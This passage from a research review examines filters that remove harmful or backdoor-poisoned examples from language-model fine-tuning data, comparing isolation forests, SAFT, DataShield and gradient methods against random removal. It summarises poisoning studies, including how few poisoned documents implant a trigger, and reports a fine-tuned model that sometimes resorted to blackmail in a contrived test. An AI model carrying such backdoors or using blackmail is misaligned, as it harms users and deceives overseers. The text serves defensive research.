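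Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the scores of the harmless and harmful pairs follow bell curves of equal width, these two rates imply that the centres of the curves are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. That distance determines the error rates at any other cut-off.

| Share of data removed | Harmful pairs removed | Harmless pairs removed | Harmful pairs left | Precision |
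|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 25 | 125 | 75% |
| 2% | 110 | 90 | 90 | 55% |
| 6.5% | 160 | 490 | 40 | 25% |
| 10% | 173 | 827 | 27 | 17% |
| 20% | 189 | 1,811 | 11 | 9% |

Raising the cut-off from 6.5% to 10% deletes another 350 pairs, of which 13 are harmful. That is worthwhile only if leaving one harmful pair in the data is worse than losing about 26 harmless ones.

### The contamination setting

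Most isolation forest software lets the user choose in advance what share of the data to remove. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, this is the contamination setting. If the user enters 0.02, the library places the threshold so that about 2% of the data fall beyond it, whatever the scores are. The alternative, "auto", flags every point with a score above 0.5. In the earlier example, it would flag four of the eight pairs: the openly harmful request, one backdoor example and two ordinary questions.

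Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, explain that setting contamination to the true share of anomalies works if the ranking is perfect, because the threshold then falls exactly between the anomalies and everything else. When the true share of harmful pairs is 2%, a setting of 1% leaves at least 100 of them in the data however good the ranking is, and a setting of 5% deletes at least 300 harmless pairs. With an imperfect ranking, even the true share can be a poor choice. In the table, a setting of 2% misses 90 of the 200 harmful pairs.

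In practice the true share is usually unknown. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) uses an isolation forest to look for label errors. It had no trusted labels to estimate the share from, so it reports results for five settings from 0.01 to 0.20. Someone with labels from similar data can measure the trade-off directly. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), the 20% of security events that a forest ranked as most unusual included all the malicious ones, while the top 2.5% included 40% of them.

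The setting may matter less than this suggests. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave isolation forests and two other detectors the wrong contamination ratios on six datasets, mostly of network traffic. Accuracy mostly held up and sometimes improved, but it fell for all three detectors on credit card data and for the isolation forest on one of the traffic datasets.

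However, their test sets contained roughly equal numbers of normal and anomalous points, which may explain much of the result. On a balanced test set, the filter in the table would be 77% accurate at the true setting of 2% and 89% accurate at 10%. The higher setting looks better because missed anomalies count as much as false alarms on a balanced test set. In a training set with 49 harmless pairs for every harmful one, raising the setting from 2% to 10% deletes more than 700 additional harmless pairs.

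### Estimating the share from the data

Some methods set the cut-off from the scores themselves. A common rule flags scores above the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. If the scores follow a bell curve, this removes about 0.35% of clean data, or 35 pairs in 10,000. A distribution with a longer upper tail would lose more.

*Extending Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection in Big Data via K-Means* (2021) combines the two detectors by running k-means with two clusters on the forest's scores, so the user does not need to enter a contamination rate. But if the data are clean and their scores form a single bell curve, k-means still splits the scores in the middle, and the filter would delete about half of the dataset.

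Perini and colleagues estimate the contamination rate more carefully. Their method runs several detectors and uses each example's scores as its new coordinates. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped groups to these points and orders the groups from most to least anomalous. Next, it estimates how likely it is that only the most extreme group is anomalous, or the two most extreme, and so on, up to about a quarter of the data. The combined sizes of the groups give a range of plausible contamination rates. The user has to specify how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies and how likely it is that more than 15% are anomalous.

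On 22 benchmark datasets, thresholds based on the average of this range worked better than those from several other methods. For fine-tuning data, though, this average would estimate the share of outliers rather than harmful examples. In a coding dataset, 300 stray recipes would raise the estimate even though they are harmless, and it would miss 200 harmful pairs that resemble ordinary coding questions.

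### Clean data and GradSentry

If a user suspects poisoned data but the set is clean, the filter should delete almost nothing. A fixed contamination setting cannot do this, because a setting of 0.02 removes 200 pairs from any set of 10,000, clean or poisoned.

*GradSentry* uses neither a preset share nor clustering. For each pair, the filter takes the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and computes the 16 largest singular values of a part of it. These measure how strong the gradient is along each of its main directions. Dividing each value by the sum of all 16 gives the shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is their entropy,

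H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The idea is that a clean pair mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned pair also has to connect a trigger to a response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The filter then fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and puts the cut-off at the lowest point between the clean and poisoned peaks. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the filter uses a cut-off of 0.7.

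With Llama-2-7B and 10% of the data poisoned, the filter had 100% recall on four question-answering datasets, each tested with four kinds of backdoor, and the attack success rate fell to zero in every case. Recall stayed at 100% for poison shares from 1% to 90%. Precision was about 95% or higher on three of the datasets but only 54% to 58% on WebQA. All the poisoned responses contained the same added text, so these results cover a narrow kind of poison.

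In a further test without poison, *GradSentry* measured how much of each dataset the filter kept and compared the results with those of CUBE and GraCeFul, two clustering filters described in earlier sections.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5% | 52.5% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 56.8% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 91.2% | 91.7% | 99.4% |
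| Average | 73.4% | 79.4% | 97.2% |

*GradSentry* suggests that clustering methods may force examples into abnormal groups even when the dataset is clean, especially if it is diverse. k-means would have the same problem under any rule that always deletes the smallest cluster. An isolation forest set to remove 3% of examples would keep 97% of every clean dataset, about the same as GradSentry's average, but it would still remove only 3% if a tenth of the data were poisoned.

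The fallback cut-off of 0.7 is a weak point because it could delete many clean pairs with some models. The best cut-off was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. The filter is also most likely to use the fallback when the data is clean.

### Removing what either filter flags, or only what both flag

Suppose each detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. If the user deletes every pair that either one flags, a harmful pair survives only if both miss it. Recall is then 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the user deletes only the pairs that both flag, recall is 0.6² = 36% and the false positive rate is 0.05² = 0.25%.

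These gains are larger than one filter could achieve by moving its cut-off. Under the bell-curve assumption, a single filter of this quality would have a recall of 73% at a false positive rate of 9.75%, and 18% at 0.25%.

But the detectors are probably not independent when both use the same embeddings. A harmless question in Finnish may be far from every centroid and also easy to isolate, so both would flag it. Both would miss a harmful pair if the embedding barely encodes what makes it harmful. Let r be the rate at which each detector flags a group of pairs, and let ρ be the correlation between their decisions within the group. The share of the group that both detectors flag is then r² + ρr(1 − r). The table applies this formula to the running example.

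| Rule | Correlation | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | n/a | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Either flags | 0 | 84% | 9.75% | 15% |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 72% | 7.4% | 17% |
| Both flag | 0 | 36% | 0.25% | 75% |
| Both flag | 0.5 | 48% | 2.6% | 27% |

Correlated errors harm the stricter rule most. A correlation of 0.5 increases the number of harmless pairs the rule deletes from about 25, when errors are independent, to about 257.

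The two detectors can also complement each other if they catch different kinds of harmful pairs. Suppose that 100 harmful pairs are scattered and 100 form a tight group. An isolation forest catches 90% of the scattered pairs and 30% of the group, while a rule that deletes small k-means clusters catches 30% of the scattered pairs and 90% of the group. Each has an overall recall of 60%, but together they catch 93%, compared with 84% for two independent filters with the same recall. The distance-to-centroid rule would complement the forest less well because it also tends to flag scattered points. Giving each filter a different embedding, such as one of the prompts and one of the responses, should also make their errors less alike.

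The overlap between harm filters can be much greater than chance. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared filters for pretraining data, including three toxicity classifiers that each removed less than 1% of mentions of people, so independent decisions would seldom coincide. Yet profanity-check also flagged 35.8% of the sentences that a FastText classifier flagged and 90% of those that Perspective flagged. Some of this overlap comes from sentences that really are toxic, and these filters were classifiers rather than outlier detectors. A user can label a sample of the pairs that both detectors flag to estimate how many are actually harmful.

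### How many missed examples matter

Whether 40 remaining harmful pairs are acceptable depends on how they affect the model. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added 100, 500 or 1,500 openly harmful pairs to five task datasets and fine-tuned five models on each mixture. They also tried five moderation filters on the 1,500 pairs. GPT-4o caught the most, 1,108 (74%), and the others caught between 602 and 1,075. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with only the 392 pairs that GPT-4o had missed.

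The table gives the share of 700 harmful test questions that some of the models answered harmfully. The SQL dataset has about 78,000 database queries, NL2BASH has 27,000 computer commands, and SAMSum has 15,000 chat summaries.

| Model and dataset | None added | 100 | 392 missed by GPT-4o | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, SQL | 4.5% | 51.1% | 46.6% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2B, SAMSum | 4.1% | 10.4% | 25.7% | 48.1% | 62.9% |
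| Mistral 7B, SQL | 13.7% | 45.4% | 51.4% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, SQL | 0.0% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, NL2BASH | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 56.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 0.9% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 40.6% |

A hundred harmful pairs barely affected Llama 2 but made Gemma answer half of the harmful questions after training on SQL. The damage also levels off as harmful pairs are added. With 1,500 pairs, the models answered more than half of the harmful questions in 24 of the 25 combinations. Gemma trained on SQL answered at least as many with 500, so a filter that caught two thirds of the 1,500 would not have helped in that case.

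The damage also depends on which pairs the filter misses. For Llama 2 on NL2BASH, the 392 pairs that the moderation filter missed did far less damage than 500 randomly chosen ones, probably because such a filter catches the most blatant pairs and misses the milder ones. An outlier filter instead misses the pairs that look most ordinary in the embedding space, and these may be as harmful as the ones it catches. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines which examples of bad advice cause the wider damage.

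Experiments on a different effect, emergent misalignment, suggest that models tolerate much larger shares of bad data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or 75% were insecure code. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active at 5%, before misalignment showed up in behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues do not consider 25% a safe limit, because other studies have poisoned models with far less.

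Whether a model appears misaligned also depends on the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed harmful recipes for fish dishes with good recipes for other food. Models trained on mixtures with 10% to 30% harmful recipes could look aligned on standard questions yet misbehave when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. They misbehaved on such prompts more often as the harmful share rose.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) found a threshold of 7.5% for harmful medical advice in the fine-tuning data of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A method designed to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning drew out no harmful answers below that share, while at 7.5%, 13.3% of answers were harmful. But the test had only 30 prompts, and a model that answers one prompt in ten harmfully has about a 4% chance of producing no harmful answers in 30. Comparing the model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning detected the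 contamination at 1%. CANARY audits the finished model and cannot show which training examples to remove.

For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter much more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number also mattered more than the share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

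These results conflict if each is read as a general limit. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples, so the share and the number of bad examples rose together, and it is unclear from their results which mattered. In Yang and colleagues' data, neither the share nor the number alone explains the damage. For Llama 2, 500 harmful pairs were 0.6% of the SQL data and 3.3% of the SAMSum data, yet they did eight times as much damage in SQL. The SQL dataset was larger, so training on it took about five times as many steps, which may partly explain the difference.

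The kind of harm probably matters too. Good health advice directly opposes bad health advice, so adding more of it should weaken what the model learns from the bad advice. But adding more ordinary examples would not contradict the backdoor, because they don't show the model what to do when a trigger appears.

The number of poisoned pairs matters for the cut-off because a low contamination rate can make a dataset seem safer than it is. If the running example grew to 100,000 pairs with the same 200 poisoned ones, the contamination rate would fall to 0.2%. A filter with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would still leave 40 poisoned pairs, but it would now delete 4,990 harmless ones, for a precision of 3%.

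However, a backdoor does not always survive when a filter misses a small number of poisoned examples. In one of *GradSentry*'s tests on WebQA, GraCeFul missed about 39 of 340 poisoned examples, but the attack success rate was zero.

### Who loses data

Deleting harmless pairs can make the model worse at its task. In the WebQA tests, CUBE deleted all the poisoned pairs but also about a fifth of the harmless ones. The model's accuracy was 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points lower than without a filter.

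The losses may also fall mainly on small groups. Suppose 100 of the 9,800 harmless pairs are in Finnish and the filter flags 80 of them, along with 410 others. The false positive rate is still 5% overall and 4.2% for the other pairs, but the filter removes most of the Finnish data. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) describes the same risk for minority groups in general.

There is direct evidence of this for isolation forests, though not from text. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) shrank one group in a dataset by dropping members at random. The forest then flagged that group more often, with a higher false positive rate and lower precision, because the group's remaining points were sparser and easier to isolate. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, put the larger group at a disadvantage instead. The choice of detector therefore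 affects whose data is removed, even when the total removed is the same.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured such losses in web text by counting mentions of named people before and after filtering. One list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. All the word lists and toxicity classifiers in the study removed mentions of women at the highest rate, although for some the difference was tiny.

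They also tested quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted collection. These are closer to outlier filtering, since both penalise unusual text. The filter based on the OpenWebText collection removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful. Deleting 45% of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged sentences.

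One remedy is to rank pairs within each language or topic and remove the same share from each. This prevents the filter from deleting nearly all of a small group, but it works poorly when most of the harmful pairs are in one group. If 150 of the 200 harmful pairs are among 1,000 pairs in one language, removing 5% of each language deletes only 50 pairs from that one and leaves at least 100 harmful ones.

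## Effects of filtering on harmful outputs

A filter with higher recall or precision does not always produce a safer model. In an example from *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a known cause of emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless chats. Each filter removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. They then fine-tuned a model on the rest and had GPT-4o judge its answers to eight general questions, 100 per question.

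| Examples removed by | Recall | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC uses gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to the misaligned answers. The activation method compares how fine-tuning changes the model's activations on an example with how it changes them on the test questions. EK-FAC had higher recall, but its filtered data led to twice as many misaligned answers.

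After random removal, half of the training data was still bad advice, but the rate of misaligned answers fell by 4.8 points, presumably because the model trained on half as much data. EK-FAC lowered the rate by 6.6 points, so nearly three quarters of its apparent benefit did not depend on detecting bad advice. With 800 answers per model, the remaining 1.8 points could be due to chance.

A test of a filter needs a random-removal control as well as a model trained on all the data. Some researchers also train a model after removing every example known to be harmful, to see what perfect detection would achieve. Each condition needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can give noticeably different results.

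None of the studies discussed here tests k-means or an isolation forest as an outlier filter on openly harmful fine-tuning data. RFTC comes closest, because it uses k-means and reduced attack success rates to zero, but it removes backdoor poison. The evidence on openly harmful and safety-degrading examples comes from related filters, most of which need some examples that a person or classifier has already labelled harmful.

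### SAFT

The filter most like the two detectors is SAFT, which Choi, Du and Li (2024) introduced in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. It takes an embedding of every training pair from the model that is about to be fine-tuned and subtracts the average embedding from each. It then finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the embeddings vary most. This is the first singular vector, and it is also the first direction that PCA would find. A pair with centred embedding z gets the score

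s = ⟨z, v⟩²,

which is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The filter deletes pairs with scores above a threshold. The reasoning is that harmful pairs lie farther from the centre than harmless ones, so the direction of greatest variation should point towards them. SAFT can also average the scores from several directions.

If SAFT used every direction, the squared projections would add up to the squared distance from the average, and SAFT would rank the pairs exactly as the k-means distance-to-centroid rule does with a single cluster. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that using every direction would work poorly. SAFT's ranking score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was 0.69 with one direction, 0.67 with four and 0.59 with 32, the most they tested. An isolation forest might lose the signal in the same way, because it spreads its cuts over all the coordinates.

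Unlike either detector, SAFT uses a small amount of labelled data. Choi and colleagues chose its threshold and number of directions using a separate set of 100 examples labelled harmful or harmless.

They tested the filter on sets of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset labeled for harmfulness, and varied the share of harmful pairs. The table gives the percentage of test questions that Llama-2-7B-chat answered harmfully after fine-tuning, as judged by a moderation model. For the "Prompting" row, they asked a language model whether each pair was harmful.

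| Harmful share of the data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 35.2% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Prompting | 35.2% | 34.9% | 37.9% | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Random removal | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| SAFT | 27.6% | 27.8% | 29.1% | 28.8% | 29.6% |

The best-known figure from this work, a 27.8% reduction in harmfulness, is a relative drop from 39.9% to 28.8%, or 11.1 percentage points. Random removal accounts for 2 of those points. Across the table, SAFT reduces harmfulness by 5 to 9 points more than random removal does.

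SAFT achieved this even though it detected harmful pairs rather poorly. When 30% of the data was harmful, the one-direction version removed 530 of the 900 harmful pairs and about 450 of the 2,100 harmless ones. The remaining data was still 18% harmful, but the model trained on it answered fewer questions harmfully than one trained on unfiltered data that was only 15% harmful. Its rate was also 2.4 points lower than that of a model trained after removing all 900 harmful pairs, which answered 32.0% of the questions harmfully. Choi and colleagues conclude that some pairs labelled harmless also weaken safety, and that SAFT removes some of these. The 2.4-point difference is small, but the 32.0% rate is hard to explain if only the pairs labelled harmful weaken safety.

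Harmful pairs made up a much larger share of the data in these experiments than in the running example, where they are 200 of 10,000. A harmful group at distance δ adds 0.21δ² to the variance when it makes up 30% of the data, but only about 0.02δ² at 2%, by the formula from the discussion of PCA. At 2%, the direction of greatest variation would more likely reflect subject or length, and SAFT would delete pairs on unusual subjects.

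SAFT's advantage also shrank on a second dataset, where Choi and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on BeaverTails. On 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the rate of harmful answers was 18.7% without filtering, 16.3% after random removal and 14.8% after SAFT, so more than half of the improvement came from having less data.

Choi and colleagues measured usefulness by how similar the model's answers were to reference answers. This score hardly changed in any condition, even when 30% of the data was harmful, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect a small loss of usefulness.

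### Two filters called DataShield

Two research groups each published a filter named DataShield in 2026. Both filters look for examples that degrade safety, and each group tested its filter by removing the highest-scoring 20% of Alpaca or Dolly. Unlike k-means and isolation forests, both filters need harmful prompts paired with complying answers and with refusals.

The DataShield of Zhang and colleagues uses the direction that separates compliant responses from refusals in a model's activations, which they computed from 100 harmful prompts. The score for a training pair is

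(h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

where v is this direction, h(y′) is the average activation over the response in the dataset and h(y) is the same for the response the model would have given by itself. A high score means that the training response is more compliant than the model already is. Generating a response to every prompt would take too long, so they use the activation at the end of the prompt as a substitute for h(y).

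The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4 for samples of 10,000 examples. SEAL is a filter that trains a model to rank examples. The column before SEAL is for the gradient method of He and colleagues.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All data | He et al. | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
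| Llama3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 43.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

DataShield had the lowest rate in every row, but only Llama3 trained on Alpaca came close to its original safety. Llama3 still complied with 60% of harmful requests after training on filtered Dolly data.

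This experiment has no control in which examples were removed at random, and the effect of a smaller dataset is hard to predict. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 random Alpaca examples. Llama3.1 then complied with 26.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 61.8% after training on 10,000 examples. Llama3 showed the opposite pattern, complying with 36.8% after training on 1,000 examples and 23.8% after training on 10,000.

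Zhang and colleagues also ranked the examples in Dolly with Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier. It did fairly well at identifying the most harmful examples, although classifiers have a poor reputation for finding safety-degrading data. Fine-tuning Llama3 on the 1,000 examples it rated most unsafe led to an attack success rate of 82.5%, compared with 91.0% for DataShield's top 1,000. The gap was much wider for the 1,000 examples ranked safest, which led to rates of 66.8% with Llama Guard and 2.0% with DataShield.

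The other filter comes from Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs*. They wanted scores that would work for any model, so they took hidden states from three, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested the filtered data on four others. In each source model they use the three layers with the most influence on refusals, which they find by LARF's method. They then compute the 16 main directions of the unsafe reference answers and the 16 main directions of the safe ones. If the columns of U are one of these sets of directions and h is a pair's hidden state,

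φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

is the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies along them. The risk score is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three models.

This test did include random removal. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on HarmBench after fine-tuning on Alpaca, then on Dolly. SOT is an earlier filter that weights examples by comparing them with safe and harmful references.

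| Model | All data | Random removal | SOT | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-medium | 76.0% / 78.5% | 70.2% / 73.1% | 32.8% / 34.2% | 23.5% / 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0% / 42.5% | 36.8% / 34.8% | 24.8% / 27.1% | 14.7% / 16.1% |
| Gemma2-27B | 51.3% / 63.2% | 49.2% / 49.8% | 29.2% / 30.8% | 23.8% / 18.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 31.1% / 38.4% | 29.3% / 29.3% | 18.1% / 20.2% | 11.5% / 11.6% |

Random removal lowered the rate of harmful outputs by 2 to 13 percentage points. Averaged over both datasets and two sets of harmful prompts, the rate was 48.0% with all the data, 42.4% after random removal, 23.7% after SOT and 15.1% after DataShield. The abstract gives the improvement over earlier filters as 14.6%, but the difference between the SOT and DataShield averages is 8.6 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. Usefulness, measured as a win rate on general instructions, fell only from 68.1%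 to 67.7%.

Wu, Qi and colleagues also tried scoring pairs by the unsafe directions alone. On Dolly, this filter made two of three models less safe than no filter. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 42.5% to 46.4% for Qwen3 and from 38.4% to 44.5% for Gemma3. Removing the wrong fifth of a dataset can evidently make a model less safe, and an outlier detector has no safe or unsafe references to guard against this.

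Another tested method avoids deleting whole examples by leaving the segments with the highest risk scores out of the loss. The model still reads the full response during training but does not learn to produce those segments. The average attack success rate was 14.9%, about the same as for removing examples.

### Gradients for 939,343 examples

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers filtered Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, by removing the 20% (about 188,000) whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses.

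To save storage, Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compressed the gradient at each layer into two vectors, u and v, of 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example and an unsafe reference is

Σ (u · u′)(v · v′),

summed over the layers, where the primes mark the reference's vectors. Embedding the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. The references were 43,469 unsafe responses. The researchers divided these into clusters and compared each training example with the cluster centres. Clustering therefore served to summarise the known harmful data, and they did not look for clusters in the training data.

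They compared the result with random removal, with the method of He and colleagues, and with removing the 20% that a judge model, Qwen3-8B, rated least safe. The table shows the success rate, averaged over three training runs, of an automated attack that appends text to harmful requests.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge model | He et al. | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
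| Llama3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The reported reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Filtering with the judge model was little better than random removal for three of the four models, although the judge has access to the text and should easily detect openly harmful content. Against a second attack, spread over several turns of conversation, the gradient filter lowered the success rate by only 3 to 7 points.

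Qwen followed instructions correctly 37.2% of the time after training on all the data, 46.1% after filtering, and 45.2% after random removal. Because random removal raised the score almost as much as filtering, the increase is weak evidence that the filter made the model more useful. The low score on the full data was probably due to chance, since the standard error across those runs was 7.4 points. Most other usefulness scores changed little.

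The filter removed examples that a reader would not pick out as harmful. It deleted about 40% of two safety training datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which is twice the average rate, and the deleted examples included plain refusals. It also disproportionately removed worked solutions in which a program had failed with an error message, and simple requests to write a Python function. Reddy and colleagues consider these patterns suggestive and do not claim that such examples cause harmful outputs.

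### Behaviour that survives removal

Rosser and Lee first tested their methods in the financial-advice experiment, then tried a harder problem. For the harder problem, they fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B, which could not yet act reliably as an assistant, on about 25,000 general examples. They then looked for the examples responsible for seven of the resulting model's behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning towards liberal views and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the highest-ranked 10% or 25% of the examples and trained again.

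The kinds of filter that had worked on financial advice now mostly failed. Targeted removal beat random removal for only one of the seven behaviours, refusing harmful requests. About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but the model used such phrases just as often after the filters had removed 10% of the data. Models trained only on coding problems also developed many of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the original model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out.

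Rosser and Lee also tried deleting the bold formatting from training examples, but this did not reduce the model's use of bold. A reader commenting on their post reported an effect in a quick replication that removed bold text from the right examples.

Six of the seven behaviours are matters of style or opinion, so these failures do not show that filters cannot remove harmful behaviour. In the one success, removing the examples that teach refusal made the model refuse less. This is a concern because a k-means filter that deletes a tight cluster of refusals could have the same effect.

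Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem with two traits of Gemini 3 Flash. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but keeping the prompts and replacing their answers with ones from other companies' models removed the trait. The same happened with blackmail when the researchers tried both methods on 540 role-play prompts. They suggest that when the clearest examples of a behaviour are missing, the model generalises from related ones.

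### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested this difference on a training set of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chats. Epifano picked some of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or replaced their answers with correct ones written by another model. The rest of the data and the number of training steps stayed the same. After training on the original data, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers to general questions 28.5% of the time.

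| Share of bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting 10%, 25% or 50% of the harmful examples is equivalent to using a filter with that recall that never removes a harmless example. Even at 50% recall, which cut the harmful share of the data from a half to a third, misaligned answers fell by only 2.2 points.

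Rosser and Lee's activation filter also left data that was about one third bad, but the rate fell from 18.7% to 6.1%. Several differences from Epifano's experiments could explain this. Rosser and Lee's filter removed the examples most closely tied to the behaviour, whereas Epifano deleted bad examples at random. Their filtered model also saw half as many examples as the unfiltered one, while Epifano's models all trained for the same number of steps. A filter that misses half of the harmful examples may therefore lose little or almost all of its benefit, depending on which half it misses and how long training lasts.

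Correction also improved the model's medical advice. On questions outside the training data, correcting a quarter of the bad answers raised a judge's quality score by 17.3 points out of 100, compared with 4.5 points for deleting them. Epifano also found that correction led to a lower rate of misaligned answers than deletion, by 5.1 points with Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice.

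To test whether correction helps simply by adding good data, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions. The misalignment rate was 23.1%, roughly halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Correct answers about unrelated subjects such as bicycles and pets, written by the same model, lowered it to 21.8%. Having a model paraphrase 10% of the bad answers while keeping their errors did not help, and the rate was 29.6%.

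Good data also reduced misalignment when it was introduced after training on the harmful data. Epifano trained the models from the unmodified mixture for another 107 steps on corrected medical answers, which reduced misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chats reduced them to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked just as well as the corrected ones, so this repair does not require finding the harmful examples. Epifano did not test whether the misalignment would return on prompts that resemble the bad training data, and all the main results come from three training runs and a very small set of trainable parameters.

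Correcting flagged answers instead of deleting them would change the effect of false positives in outlier filtering. Suppose a filter flags 500 pairs in the running example, of which 150 are harmful. Deleting all 500 would lose 350 harmless pairs. Rewriting all 500 answers would keep every question, including the ones in Finnish, though a poor rewriter could make good answers worse. None of these studies combined rewriting with k-means or an isolation forest.

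### Harmful examples that matter more for some models

Even when all the data is harmful, some examples do more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* measures this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice. OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on all of them, and removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. When the examples were ranked by influence using EK-FAC, removing the top 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the bottom 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each figure is an average over 12 training runs.

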